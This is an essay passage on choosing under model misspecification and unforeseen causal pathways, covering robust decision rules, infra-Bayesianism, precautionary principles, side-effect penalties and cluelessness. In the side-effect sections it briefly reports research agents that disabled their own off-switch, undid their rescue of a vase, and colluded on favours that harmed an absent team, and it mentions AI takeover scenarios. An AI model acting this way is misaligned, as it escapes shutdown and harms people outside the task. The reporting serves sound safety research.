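Suppose that in two climate models, a policy produces either a gain of 10 or a loss of 20. The probability of the loss is 5 per cent in the first model and 15 per cent in the second. The alternative to the policy is a guaranteed gain of 2.

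| | First model | Second model | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value of the policy | 8.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Value with entropy penalty, λ = 10 | 3.3 | −3.5 | −3.5 |

Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, applied to the two models, favours the policy, since 5.5 is more than 2. The new criterion favours the certain 2, even though both models predict that the policy will do better on average. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues call a decision-maker *misspecification neutral* if they always follow the models when they agree. They prove that, within their theory, these are exactly the decision-makers who apply the worst-case rule to Q. Such a person is cautious about which model is right but trusts that one of them is.

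The theory separates what a person can defend to others from what they choose. A preference is defensible if it holds under every model, after allowing for errors in that model. With the entropy penalty, the policy is better than the certain 2 under the first model but not under the second, so neither option is defensibly better. An axiom called caution then requires the person to choose the certain 2. The theory builds on *Objective and Subjective Rationality*, in which Itzhak Gilboa and colleagues connect unanimity across a set of priors with the worst-case rule.

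Someone who rejects the caution axiom can average the robust values instead. With 90 per cent of the weight on the first model, the policy is worth about 2.6, which is enough to justify it. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues reinterpret the 90 per cent as the person's credence that the first model is the *best approximation* in the set, which avoids assigning a probability of being true to a model the person believes is false. One of the models will be the best approximation even if all are wrong, so these credences can sensibly add up to 1.

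Bocconi University's *When models are wrong*, a summary for general readers, describes misspecified models as lacking some of the variables needed to represent reality. The criterion can protect against a missing variable if the variable's effects are among the outcomes the models already allow. Suppose the Governor's model gives a 5 per cent chance that the snake population will rise to 2 under the bounty, only because snake numbers are unpredictable. The bounty's expected utility is −1.2, but its robust value is −2.3 with an entropy penalty and λ = 1. If inaction is worth a certain −2, he should drop the bounty, even if he has never thought of breeding. The bounty fails this test whenever its modelled chance of an increase is above about 3 per cent.

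In the original example, however, his model assigns zero probability to an increase, so the bounty's robust value is −1 for every λ, and he goes ahead.

Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues build this gap into their theory with an axiom they call objective Q-coherence. If two acts have the same result with probability 1 under every structured model, the person must be indifferent between them. An act that pays +1 except in circumstances that all the models rule out must therefore be worth exactly +1. They note that without the axiom, c could be any statistical distance, including one that puts a finite penalty on outcomes the models exclude.

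### Reaching outcomes that the models exclude

*ε-contamination* is a simpler rule that does reach these outcomes. The agent gives weight 1 − ε to its reference model and the remaining ε to a completely arbitrary distribution, r. It then applies Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule to all the mixtures (1 − ε)q + εr. The worst choice of r puts all its weight on the worst outcome, so

V(a) = (1 − ε) × E_q[u(a)] + ε × (utility of the worst outcome).

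This is Halpern and colleagues' formula with the surprise probability ξ(a) set to ε and the surprise value v* set to the worst outcome. Suppose the reference model assigns probability 1 to an outcome worth +1, but the worst outcome the agent can conceive of is worth −100. The act is then worth 1 − 101ε, the same as if the model had given the loss probability ε. That is about 0.90 if ε is 0.1 per cent, and −0.01 if ε is 1 per cent.

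If the Governor uses the same ε and the same worst outcome for every act, his reserve is uniform and can't lead him to reject the bounty. To reject it, he would need a larger ε for the bounty than for inaction.

That changes if the arbitrary distribution ranges over states of the world, as in Gilboa and Schmeidler's framework, where an act assigns a result to each state. Suppose the Governor lists one state in which people would breed snakes for a bounty and one in which they wouldn't. Inaction gives −2 in both, so contamination doesn't lower its value. The bounty gives −5 in the first and −1 in the second, so he rejects it once ε exceeds one quarter. This version can favour safe acts while using the same ε for every act. But inaction counts as safe only because he hasn't listed a state in which it goes wrong, so a gap in his list can make an act look safer than it is.

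### Hypotheses that describe part of the world

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel (Diffractor) presented *infra-Bayesianism* in 2020 as a theory of learning without realisability. Their *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* starts from the idea that an agent too small to learn the whole environment may still learn some of its properties. For example, it might learn that every other bit in a stream is 0. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis must also assign probabilities to the remaining bits, but an infra-Bayesian hypothesis can leave them open by including every distribution in which every other bit is 0.

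The agent evaluates its plans as if an opponent, whom Appel and Kosoy call Murphy, chose the worst distribution the hypothesis allows. Suppose the agent can bet on each bit, winning 1 if it is right and losing 1 if it is wrong. If the hypothesis predicts 0 for half the bits and leaves the rest open, the agent should bet on 0 for that half and decline the other bets. This guarantees an average of one half per bit, however complicated the process that produces the other bits.

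Learning from evidence is harder with a set of distributions. In one of Appel and Kosoy's examples, the agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". In environment A, it earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In environment B, it earns 0.5 after tails whatever it says, but after heads it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The agent has no probabilities for A and B. After tails, saying "tails" earns more in A and makes no difference in B, so the agent only has to decide what to say after heads.

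| What the agent plans to say after heads | Expected reward in A | Expected reward in B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Heads" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

Before the toss, the better of these plans is to say "tails" after heads. But if the coin comes up heads and the agent considers only what can happen next, either answer could earn 1 or 0, so the plan no longer seems better. Appel and Kosoy solve this by having the agent remember its expected earnings if the coin had landed tails, 0.5 in A and 0.25 in B. Adding these amounts to what it can still earn reproduces the table, so the agent keeps to its plan.

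More recent work measures how fast such an agent can learn. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, study an agent that acts over T rounds. A model M gives each action a set of possible distributions over observations. On every round, the environment can choose any distribution from the set for the chosen action, and it can base the choice on everything the agent has done so far. The model's value is the average reward per round that the best action guarantees under M. Regret is

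T × (value of M) − the agent's expected total reward,

in the worst environment that M allows.

They chose this standard because, if the agent had to match the best action in hindsight, its regret in some problems would grow exponentially with the length of an episode. By their standard, regret can grow as slowly as the square root of the number of episodes, T. For problems with S states, A actions and H steps per episode, their bound is of the order of H√(S³AT), compared with H²(SAT²)^(1/3) in earlier work. Running 1,000 times as many episodes multiplies the new bound by about 32 and the old one by 100. With 10 steps, 100 states and 10 actions, however, the new bound becomes lower only after about a billion episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms.

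Appel and Kosoy's algorithm also isn't computationally efficient. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, found a special case that has an efficient learner, one whose running time grows polynomially with the size of the problem. In this case, each hypothesis is a set of linear equations connecting the agent's action to the average outcome, and the opponent can choose any distribution that satisfies them. The regret again grows roughly as the square root of T. Kosoy and Pathak also show that several small generalisations make the problem NP-hard, so they probably have no efficient learner.

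A simpler version of the learner repeats one action for a block of rounds and averages the outcomes. If the average falls outside the range it currently treats as possible, the learner widens the range. It then chooses the action with the best worst case within the new range. The range starts out narrow, so the learner is optimistic about anything it hasn't yet seen go wrong. It never has to learn about possibilities that the opponent doesn't use.

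A Governor who learned like this would start by assuming that the bounty leads to no snakes, and so would offer it. When the population rose to 2, he would widen the range for the bounty to include 2, making its worst case −5, and go back to inaction, which scores −2. He would have recovered from his mistake without ever describing breeding. But he would have suffered the −5 once, and the example works only if the snake population resets each round.

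The theory allows irreversible mistakes within an episode, but their effects can't carry over to the next one, because a model's guarantee must hold on every round, whatever happened before. The agent must also know how its reward depends on its actions and observations, and the reward must lie within a fixed range. At least one model in the agent's class must be true, meaning that the environment always stays within the sets the model allows. This is much easier to satisfy than ordinary realisability. The hypothesis "anything can happen" is always true, but it guarantees only the lowest possible reward, so the agent needs a true hypothesis that excludes something to get a useful guarantee.

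### The choice that remains

To use any of these rules, the agent must itself supply a list of outcomes, and usually also a distance from its models or a value for the worst case. Hansen and Sargent's lecture slides, *Constraint and Multiplier Preferences* (2016), list the size of the penalty as a "free parameter". Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues interpret that size as a measure of how much a person fears misspecification, and they take the set Q as given.

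The next table shows how much these choices can matter. It applies several rules to the act that yields +1 but has a 0.001 probability of −100 in the reference model. The Gini penalty is another special case of Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues' criterion. For this act, it subtracts the variance divided by 2λ from the expected value.

| Rule | Value of the act |
|---|---|
| Expected utility | 0.90 |
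| Gini penalty, λ = 10 | 0.39 |
| Worst case within 0.01 nats of the reference model | 0.18 |
| ε-contamination, ε = 1%, worst outcome −100 | −0.11 |
| Entropy penalty, λ = 10 | −31 |
| ε-contamination, ε = 1%, worst outcome −10,000 | −99 |

The agent can't choose between the Gini and entropy penalties by trying them on everyday gambles. For a fair coin toss between +1 and −1, both give about −0.05 when λ is 10. Their results differ only for rare, large losses, for which the agent has the least evidence.

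Expected utility also requires an unexplained choice, namely a prior, and some of the choices these rules require are easier to justify than a prior over everything that might happen. For instance, an agent could base ε on its record. If the worst outcome is −100, about 300 comparable trials without a surprise would bring ε down to about 1 per cent, just about low enough to make an act that otherwise yields +1 better than a certain 0.

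The record doesn't justify the −100, though. If the worst outcome were minus a million, the agent would need about three million trials to reach the same conclusion. Measuring utility from 0 to 1, as the infra-Bayesian results do, only hides the problem, because the agent still has to decide which outcome counts as 0, and choosing a worse one squeezes ordinary gains and losses closer together. If the scale runs from −100 to +1, the difference between gaining 1 and gaining nothing is about a hundredth of the scale. If it starts at minus a million, the difference is about a millionth, so a one-in-a-million chance of the worst outcome is enough to cancel the gain.

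## Precautionary rules that restrict which actions are allowed

An agent can rule out some actions in advance and then maximise expected utility over the rest. This lets it be cautious without choosing a probability or a value for the unknown. The best-known rule of this kind is the *precautionary principle* of environmental policy, which critics say rules out every action.

### The Wingspread statement and Sunstein's objection

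In January 1998, the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN) convened 32 scientists, scholars, treaty negotiators and activists at Wingspread in Wisconsin to define the precautionary principle. In their statement, which appears in SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), they wrote that people should take precautions when an activity threatens health or the environment, "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically". They put the burden of proof on the activity's proponent, not the public, and required anyone applying the principle to consider the full range of alternatives, including no action.

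Even when scientists haven't established a causal link, someone has usually suggested it, so it isn't quite an unmodelled pathway. To cover effects nobody has thought of, the precautionary principle has to apply to activities simply because they are poorly understood.

Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that a strong version of the principle "leads in no direction at all", because every option creates some risk to health or the environment. Approving a new drug exposes patients to its side effects, while delaying it leaves them with the disease. If a possible harm is enough to forbid an action, the principle forbids approval, delay and any option in between. Weaker versions avoid this problem but may have little content. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* reports the complaint that nobody thinks precautions require certainty in the first place.

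Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems useful only because people ignore some of the risks. They mind losses more than missed gains, assume nature is benign, and concentrate on hazards that come easily to mind. An agent worried about gaps in its causal model could make the same mistake. A new action draws the agent's attention to how little it knows about that action, and it may never ask what it doesn't know about carrying on as before.

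### Excluding plans that are open to surprise

Grant and Quiggin (2012), in *Bounded Awareness, Heuristics and the Precautionary Principle*, reply that an agent can often tell which of its options it understands. In their account, the agent sorts whole plans, which are rules for what to do at each point, rather than single actions. A plan is *secure* if the agent judges that nothing it has overlooked could affect the result. Rejecting a project and keeping the status quo might be secure, and Grant and Quiggin set the expected payoff of such a plan at zero. A plan is open to unfavourable surprises if induction from past experience supports the belief that an event the agent hasn't considered could push the plan's payoff below zero.

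If a secure plan exists, the strong form of their principle requires the agent to exclude every plan open to unfavourable surprises. The modified form lets the agent keep such a plan if it can add a fallback that limits the loss.

Neither form forbids ordinary risks, so a plan with a known 10 per cent chance of a known loss can still be secure. Grant and Quiggin accept that the principle might exclude every option, as Sunstein says, when no secure plan exists. Their reply to him therefore works only for agents that have at least one well-understood option.

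Their main example concerns a decision-maker who can approve or reject a project, and can first pay for a study of its hazards. Suppose approval brings a benefit of 10 and the study costs 1. She knows of a hazard with a 10 per cent chance of causing a loss of 20. She doesn't know that 30 per cent of such projects have a more serious hazard instead, with a 10 per cent chance of causing a loss of 400. The study would show which kind of project she has.

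| Plan | Value in her model | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Approve without a study (maximises expected utility in her model) | 8 | −3.4 |
| Reject without a study (strong form) | 0 | 0 |
| Study, then approve unless the hazard is serious (modified form) | 7 | 4.6 |

The strong form excludes the study as well as the project. If the study finds a serious hazard, she rejects the project and ends up 1 worse off than if she had rejected it at once, which counts as an unfavourable surprise. Grant and Quiggin offer the modified form because they find it perverse for a cautious rule to forbid an investigation.

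### When each form does better

Grant and Quiggin prove that the strong form beats maximising expected utility exactly when the plan that looks best in the agent's model is truly worth less than the secure plan, whose value is zero. The modified form beats the strong form if the plan's modelled gain, minus the value given up to have a fallback, exceeds the loss from having to use the fallback, and if an unfavourable surprise is less likely than not.

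In the example, let s be the share of projects with the serious hazard. Approving without a study is worth 8 − 38s, and studying first is worth 7 − 8s. Immediate approval is best when s is below about 3 per cent. Above that, the modified form does better, and it also beats the strong form until s reaches 87.5 per cent. The strong form beats immediate approval once s exceeds 21 per cent.

These results assume that the study always finds the serious hazard. If 30 per cent of projects have the hazard and the study detects only a fraction d of these hazards, the modified plan is worth −4.4 + 9d, which beats rejection only if the study detects at least about half of them. A study that can miss hazards also no longer limits the loss, so the modified form would exclude the plan. To use the fallback, the agent must be confident that its investigation will miss nothing.

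### Why the rule looks costly from inside the model

In the decision-maker's own model, both forms of the principle make her worse off, because she gives up a plan worth 8 for one worth 7 or 0. No such rule can look beneficial in her model, because the best plan on a shortened list can't score higher than the best plan on the full list. The benefit appears only in the table's right-hand column, which nobody can calculate without knowing about the serious hazard.

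The agent's reason for adopting the rule must therefore come from outside her model. It could be her own record of unpleasant surprises, or advice from someone better informed. Adapting a term from the psychologists Goldstein and Gigerenzer, Grant and Quiggin call a rule *ecologically rational* if it does better in the actual environment than maximising expected utility in the agent's limited model. The agent may be able to check this later, when she knows more.

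By contrast, an agent that uses a surprise probability ξ(a) and a surprise value v* includes the possibility of surprise in its calculation, so caution can look worthwhile. Grant and Quiggin avoid these numbers because they think induction about unawareness doesn't supply well-defined probabilities. But an agent deciding between their two forms has to judge whether a surprise is less likely than not, so it still needs a rough idea of how often surprises happen.

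### Who has to show that an action is safe

The principle has a clearer advantage when one party proposes an action and another approves it. In a second version of the example, the project's proponent receives the benefit of 10 and pays for any study, while society bears the damage. If the regulator approves projects by default, the proponent has no reason to commission a study. If the regulator rejects every unstudied project, the proponent expects to gain 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6 with a study and nothing without one, so it commissions the study. The total value to everyone rises from −3.4 to 4.6. This is the Wingspread burden of proof, which here gives the party better placed to look for the missing pathway a reason to do so.

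The burden of proof should sometimes fall on those who defend the status quo rather than those who propose change. In *Complexity, Climate Change and the Precautionary Principle*, Quiggin argues that carrying on as usual would raise carbon dioxide to levels beyond human experience, with too many feedbacks to model. The alternative he considers is a carbon price that cuts emissions by 60 per cent, which most estimates suggest would cost 1 to 3 per cent of economic output. Because economists understand price changes fairly well, he treats this policy as the familiar option and inaction as the one open to bad surprises. An opponent could dispute how well anyone understands such a large cut. The precautionary principle can't settle that dispute, because it applies only once the options have been sorted into familiar and unfamiliar.

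### Axioms for choice subject to surprise

Grant and Quiggin (2014), in *A preference model for choice subject to surprise*, derive this sorting from axioms about preferences. They give the agent a range of known monetary outcomes and add two unforeseen ones, a bad one below the range and a good one above it. The unforeseen outcomes can occur only if there is a surprise. The agent has ordinary probabilities for everything else, but knows only that the probability of a surprise is somewhere from 0 to 1.

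The four axioms can be put as follows:

1. When no unforeseen outcome is possible, the agent judges an act in each circumstance by the range between its result with a surprise and its result without one, and averages these judgements using its ordinary probabilities.
2. Any act open to an unforeseen bad outcome is worse than receiving the worst known outcome for certain.
3. Any act open to an unforeseen good outcome, and to no unforeseen bad one, is better than receiving the best known outcome for certain.
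4. When two acts fall into the same group, the agent compares them as if the unforeseen outcomes were the worst or best known ones.

Suppose the known outcomes run from −100 to 100. The agent would rather lose 100 for certain than take an act that yields 100 in every foreseeable case but could cause an unforeseen harm, even if only in very rare circumstances. An act open to both good and bad surprises, such as trying a new drug, also ranks at the bottom. The agent assigns no probability to surprises, which is a serious drawback because it then can't give a remote possibility less weight than a likely one.

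The axioms do give some answer when every option is open to unforeseen harm. Suppose the harm could strike in any circumstances, whichever act the agent takes. An agent that judges each act's range of values only by its worst end will be indifferent between all the acts, which is Sunstein's complaint again. An agent that also gives the better end some fixed weight will rank the acts by their modelled values, as it would with a uniform reserve.

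Grant and Quiggin also give a weak form of the precautionary principle, which permits surprises as long as the outcome stays within the known range. They show that agents who satisfy the axioms will follow it, provided a surprise never makes any available act turn out better. They recommend it only for areas such as poorly understood environmental risks. They don't expect the same presumption to hold in scientific research, where people hope for surprises.

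Grant and Quiggin think an agent with limited awareness cannot calculate how much effort to spend looking for surprises before acting. To estimate the benefit of considering further possibilities, the agent would have to consider them, and choosing how far to look is another decision made with the same limited awareness.

### Steel's consistency requirement

The philosopher Daniel Steel answers Sunstein's objection by restricting how people may write precautionary rules. According to a review of his book *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, each rule has three parts: a kind of harm, a standard of evidence linking an activity to that harm, and a precaution to take when both are present. *Consistency* requires that the rule not also recommend against its own precaution. *Efficiency* requires people to choose cheaper precautions over more expensive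 ones.

Under one precautionary rule, governments should act when there is credible evidence of a catastrophe. Steel considers climate change potentially catastrophic because it could severely harm many millions of people. An effective carbon tax would cost an estimated 1 to 3.5 per cent of world output by 2050, which he doesn't consider catastrophic. The rule therefore recommends the tax without forbidding it. The reviewer objects that Steel never says what makes a health disaster and an economic disaster equally catastrophic, so people applying the rule could disagree about whether it is consistent.

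Consistency is harder to satisfy for unmodelled pathways. If a rule forbids any action for which nobody has ruled out a catastrophe, it also forbids the carbon tax, which might have disastrous effects nobody has imagined. The standard of evidence has to be strict enough to allow the precaution. But if it requires evidence of a specific mechanism, the rule will never apply to a pathway that is missing from every model. Evidence about a class of actions can avoid both problems. For example, the fact that introduced predators have often done unexpected damage is evidence against releasing another one, but not against building a fence.

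### Penalising side effects

Computer scientists have developed a softer restriction for agents that learn from rewards. The agent may take any action, but it loses reward for changing the world more than it needs to. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) subtract β × d from the task reward, where d measures how far the agent has moved the world from a baseline and β sets the size of the penalty.

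The choice of baseline affects which changes the agent tries to prevent or undo. If the agent compares the world with its starting state, it has a reason to prevent changes it did not cause. In one test, such an agent took sushi off a conveyor belt before a hungry customer could eat it. If it compares the world with what would have happened had it never acted, it may undo its own good work. An agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, where it would be smashed. Both problems disappeared when the agent instead compared each action with doing nothing at that step.

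*Relative reachability* measures the options that an action closes off:

d = average over all states s of max(R(baseline, s) − R(current, s), 0).

R(x, s) is 1 if the agent is in state s, smaller the longer s takes to reach from x, and 0 if the agent can't get there. Suppose there are ten states, all reachable from the baseline, and travel time doesn't count. Pushing a box into a corner might cut off four of them, for a penalty of 0.4β, while pushing it sideways might cut off one, for a penalty of 0.1β. This gives the agent a reason to take the longer route that keeps the box out of the corner.

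*Attainable utility preservation* replaces states with goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent some auxiliary goals and calculate

penalty(a) = sum over goals i of |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(nothing)|,

where Qᵢ(a) is the most it could earn on goal i after action a. They divide the penalty by the total it could earn after doing nothing, multiply by a chosen constant λ, and subtract the result from the task reward. For example, if an action changes what the agent could earn on two goals from 10 and 30 to 6 and 33, the penalty is 7/40 × λ.

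Turner and colleagues used random auxiliary goals in their experiments, and as few as five were enough to stop the agent from causing side effects that nobody had described to it. They attribute this to the overlap between goals. A broken machine, for example, interferes with many goals, probably including the one the designers forgot to specify.

### Whether a penalty can register a missing pathway

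The random goals protect against gaps in what the agent values but not against gaps in what it can predict, because the agent works out its prospects for every goal from the same states and causal relationships. If walking across a room shakes a vase off a shelf next door, and the agent's states record only its own position, both penalties for breaking the vase will be zero. Krakovna and colleagues avoided this problem by giving their agent a perfect simulator to predict what would happen if it did nothing.

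A penalty might still help by accident. The Governor's model predicts that the bounty will leave no snakes, and he can't easily bring them back. Relative reachability would penalise that loss, so he might drop the bounty without considering that people might breed snakes for it. This works only if unmodelled harms tend to accompany large modelled effects. I expect they do fairly often in projects that reshape an ecosystem, but not always elsewhere, since unplugging a soldering iron looked trivial and stopped some of Layzell's oscillators.

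An agent that learns from experience instead of a model can do better at accounting for overlooked effects. The basic version of Turner and colleagues' agent learned its prospects by trial and error over 6,000 episodes. It would learn about an overlooked effect after causing it often enough, if the effect changed what the agent could observe or the reward it could earn. This kind of learning does not help with harms that can happen only once.

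The same version also missed delayed effects. In one test, the agent could disable a switch that would otherwise turn it off two steps later. At the usual discount rate, the penalty before scaling should have been 250, but it was only 1, because the agent could do nothing for one step and still disable the switch at the next. Predicting several steps ahead fixes this, but makes the agent depend on a model again.

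Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020) assume in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* that the agent's model is incomplete. They give three reasons why an agent may not know about a side effect in advance: designers find such effects hard to foresee, the agent may work in a setting unlike the one where they tested it, and users object to different effects. In one example of a side effect, a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea caught the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor.

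Saisubramanian and colleagues' own method learns a penalty for side effects from people's feedback. The designer sets a *slack*, the most the agent may give up on its main task to avoid side effects. If the best route is worth 100 and the slack is 5, the agent chooses the route with the smallest learned penalty among those worth at least 95. The agent doesn't need to observe a side effect, so the penalty can cover harm that arises through a pathway missing from its model. But somebody has to notice the harm and report it, and feedback can be late or biased. Saisubramanian and colleagues advise against using the method for safety-critical harms, because it puts the task first.

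### Side-effect penalties in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the early designs. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) keeps the comparison with doing nothing at each step, but penalises only changes for the worse. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) continues the work on feedback with an agent that learned from several kinds of human response to avoid side effects in four simulated settings.

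*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) applies these ideas to agents built on language models. It replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from a group of overseers, which can be smaller models or simple checks. An action's penalty depends on how much its scores differ from those of a conservative baseline action, such as doing nothing. The system raises the weight on the penalty after a bad outcome and lowers it after a safe one, which keeps the long-run rate of bad outcomes close to a chosen target. In tests on coding tasks and text-based games, the observed rates closely matched the targets.

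This adjustment lets the agent respond to a pathway that no overseer predicted, as long as someone records the resulting harm. But a target for the average rate offers little protection against a single disaster. The guarantee also depends on the baseline action being safe, so it needs something very like Grant and Quiggin's secure plan.

Telling agents what their actions did may work better than penalising them. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studied language-model agents that did each other favours at the expense of an absent team. A penalty on harmful favours reduced the harm, partly by making the agents less cooperative. Automatic reports of downstream errors cut the rate of harmful favours from 43.9 to 25.5 per cent, and to 20.7 per cent when the reports identified the code responsible. The overall rate of favours rose from 77.5 per cent to 82.5 and 87 per cent respectively. Such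 reports supply some causal links the agents lacked, but only for errors that the automatic tests can detect.

Agents might not seek this information on their own. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) trained small agents to use software tools, and none of the trained versions learned to ask which contact a user meant when it was unclear.

Doing nothing also remains a questionable baseline. Krakovna and colleagues gave the example of an agent driving along a winding road. If it does nothing, the car crashes, so a penalty measured against that outcome ignores coffee spilt on the seats. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a related reference point that Vanessa Kosoy proposed in 2021, the expected performance of an agent that always hands control to a human. A side-effect penalty could borrow this idea. A human driver would stay on the road, so the agent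 would be penalised for spilling the coffee. But the agent would still have to use the same incomplete model to predict what the human would do and what would follow.

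## Whether unmodelled effects leave an agent with no reason to choose

Precautionary rules and side-effect penalties both need a baseline option whose effects the agent understands fairly well. For some goals there may be no such option. Anthony DiGiovanni argues that such a goal gives an agent no reason to prefer any action to any other. If DiGiovanni is right, the goal permits every action, and so is no more helpful than a strong precautionary principle, which Sunstein complained forbids everything.

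His 2025 sequence, *The challenge of unawareness for impartial altruist action guidance*, concerns people who want to do the most good for everyone, however distant in space or time. The argument runs as follows:

1. Every option, including doing nothing, has effects that the agent has not modelled.
2. For some goals, these effects could outweigh the modelled ones.
3. The agent has no good grounds for giving them a precise value, so it can only give them a range.
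4. If one option is better on some values in the range and worse on others, the agent cannot rank the two.
5. For such goals, this is true of every pair of options, so the agent has no reason to prefer any of them.

### A donor and a climate campaign

Jim Buhler wrote an essay in October 2025 for the EA Forum's *EOL competition*, which invited responses to the book *Essays on Longtermism*. The EA Forum is a discussion site for effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Buhler describes a donor called Lola, who is a longtermist, meaning that she thinks our effects on the far future are especially important. She is considering donating to a campaign for large-scale solar geoengineering, the technique that Steele and Stefánsson's policy-maker rejected.

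Lola could not tell whether her donation is good just by knowing what the campaign would do to the climate over the next century, because a century is a tiny part of what she cares about. Even knowing its effects on the climate in the very long run would not be enough, because her donation might also affect whether countries fight over resources, or which technologies become permanent, and through these the chance that civilisation ends. Buhler calls her situation *determinative unawareness*, meaning that whether the donation is good depends mainly on possibilities she is not, or cannot be, aware of. Someone choosing a present for a friend also overlooks many effects, but these rarely determine whether it was a good present.

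Lola could reply that keeping her money is safer, but the planet will go on warming without the campaign, and the very long-run effects of that are just as obscure. She could also adopt the policy-maker's forecast that unforeseen results of new technology tend to be bad. Buhler accepts that history somewhat supports this. He adds that people may notice reasons against acting more readily than reasons for it, in which case the considerations Lola has missed would tend to favour the campaign. He sees no principled way to weigh the two points against each other.

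### Expected value under unawareness

To compare options like Lola's, DiGiovanni proposes a measure he calls *unawareness-inclusive expected value*. The agent calculates it in four steps:

1. It lists the hypotheses it is aware of and adds a catch-all for everything else.
2. It breaks each hypothesis into more detailed versions, since a phrase like "the campaign succeeds" covers many different futures.
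3. It gives each version a value. It doesn't know how likely the versions are, so it uses a set of probability distributions over them.
4. It works out the option's expected value under every distribution in the set.

Suppose a hypothesis has two versions, worth 10 and −5. One distribution gives them probabilities of 80 and 20 per cent, and another reverses these figures. The expected value is 7 under the first and −2 under the second, and DiGiovanni would report both numbers rather than average them.

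Under the *maximality rule*, one option is better than another only if it has the higher expected value under every distribution in the set. If the ranking varies across distributions, the options are *incomparable*. In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) argued that the rule is plausible and that it conflicts with many of the priorities effective altruists recommend, because the indirect effects of our actions are so important and so hard to assess.

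Unmodelled effects can destroy a clear ranking. Suppose the modelled effects of option A are worth 10 and those of option B are worth 6. The unmodelled effects of each option could add or subtract up to r, and the agent can infer nothing about B's from A's. A's lead over B then lies between 4 − 2r and 4 + 2r.

| Size of unmodelled effects, r | Value of A | Value of B | A's lead over B | Verdict |
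|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 | 4 | A is better |
| 1 | 9 to 11 | 5 to 7 | 2 to 6 | A is better |
| 3 | 7 to 13 | 3 to 9 | −2 to 10 | Incomparable |
| 100 | −90 to 110 | −94 to 106 | −196 to 204 | Incomparable |

The ranking survives only while r is below 2, half of A's modelled lead.

However, options can be comparable even when their ranges of value overlap. Suppose some event will add or subtract up to 100 whichever option the agent picks, while the effects specific to each option are no larger than 1. A is then worth between −91 and 111, and B between −95 and 107, but A is better by 2 to 6 under every distribution. As with a uniform reserve, the shared effect cancels, so the argument works only if there are large unmodelled effects that differ between the options.

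Incomparable options also differ from equally good ones. If A and B were exactly equal, adding 1 to A would make it better. When r is 3, adding 1 to A makes its lead range from −1 to 11, so the options remain incomparable. A small piece of evidence in A's favour, which would break a tie, therefore does not settle the choice between incomparable options.

An odd consequence is that an agent may have no reason to choose an option that is better than doing nothing over one that is not. Suppose doing nothing is worth 0, a cautious project is worth 1, and a bold project is worth anything from −5 to 5. The cautious project is better than doing nothing, but the bold project is incomparable with both.

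### A worked case

DiGiovanni applies his measure to research on AI control, which aims to stop AI systems from causing harm even if they try to. He sorts possible futures into four kinds: AI systems permanently take over, benevolent humans do, malevolent humans do, or something else happens.

In one version, the research makes an AI takeover 2 percentage points less likely and control by benevolent humans 1 point more likely. If a takeover is worth 0.7 and control by benevolent humans is worth 2, the research has a net value of +0.0058, but if control by benevolent humans is worth only 0.2, the net value is −0.0122. In another pair of estimates, the result depends largely on whether the research lowers the chance of a takeover by half a point or raises it by the same amount, perhaps by making AI companies complacent.

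Following Anni Leskelä, DiGiovanni separates these two kinds of doubt. An intervention is *outcome-robust* if its target is clearly worth achieving, and *implementation-robust* if it clearly moves the world towards that target without side effects that could outweigh the gain. An intervention can have one property without the other. The cobra bounty, for example, had a sensible target but failed in its implementation.

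DiGiovanni says that his numbers are arbitrary, and that this is his point, because nobody has grounds for narrower ranges. But the example only shows that the sign can change within the ranges he chose. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who defend longtermism, think that reasonable ranges are narrower. They doubt that any reasonable set of distributions includes one on which work to reduce AI risk saves only 0.001 lives per $100. DiGiovanni thinks they underestimate how easily such work could backfire. The two sides disagree only about r, which neither can measure.

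### Whether the unknown effects cancel

*Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni, 2026) restates the argument and collects the main objections. One is that unknown gains and losses cancel in expectation. MacAskill's example is everyday actions that change who will be born over the coming millennia. Any of them might do great harm this way, but the chance of doing even more good than expected balances the chance of harm. An agent that reasons like this gives the unmodelled effects an average value of zero, so A stays ahead by 4 however large r is.

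DiGiovanni replies that not knowing the direction of an effect is different from knowing that both directions are equally likely. An agent that discovers a danger it had missed gains some evidence about what else it has missed. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the reasons for becoming more pessimistic exactly matched the reasons for becoming more optimistic.

Robi Rahman responded in a comment that this is good news, since an agent with evidence about its errors can correct its estimate and act on it. DiGiovanni answered that the evidence points in several directions and that the overall correction is unclear. Part of the difficulty is that people do not discover possibilities by random sampling.

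The argument that unmodelled effects cancel out is convincing when the agent has the same evidence about those effects for both options. Leaving home a minute later may change who is born, but nothing suggests that leaving later leads to worse people. The argument is unconvincing for a cash bounty, because a bounty gives people a specific reason to change their behaviour.

An agent can still have a reason to choose A even if the unmodelled effects don't cancel. If they favour B by between 1 and 3, and A's modelled lead is more than 3, A is still the better option. DiGiovanni's conclusion requires the uncertainty about the correction for unmodelled effects to be larger than A's modelled lead. Showing that the correction isn't exactly zero doesn't establish this.

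### Whether unmodelled effects are usually small

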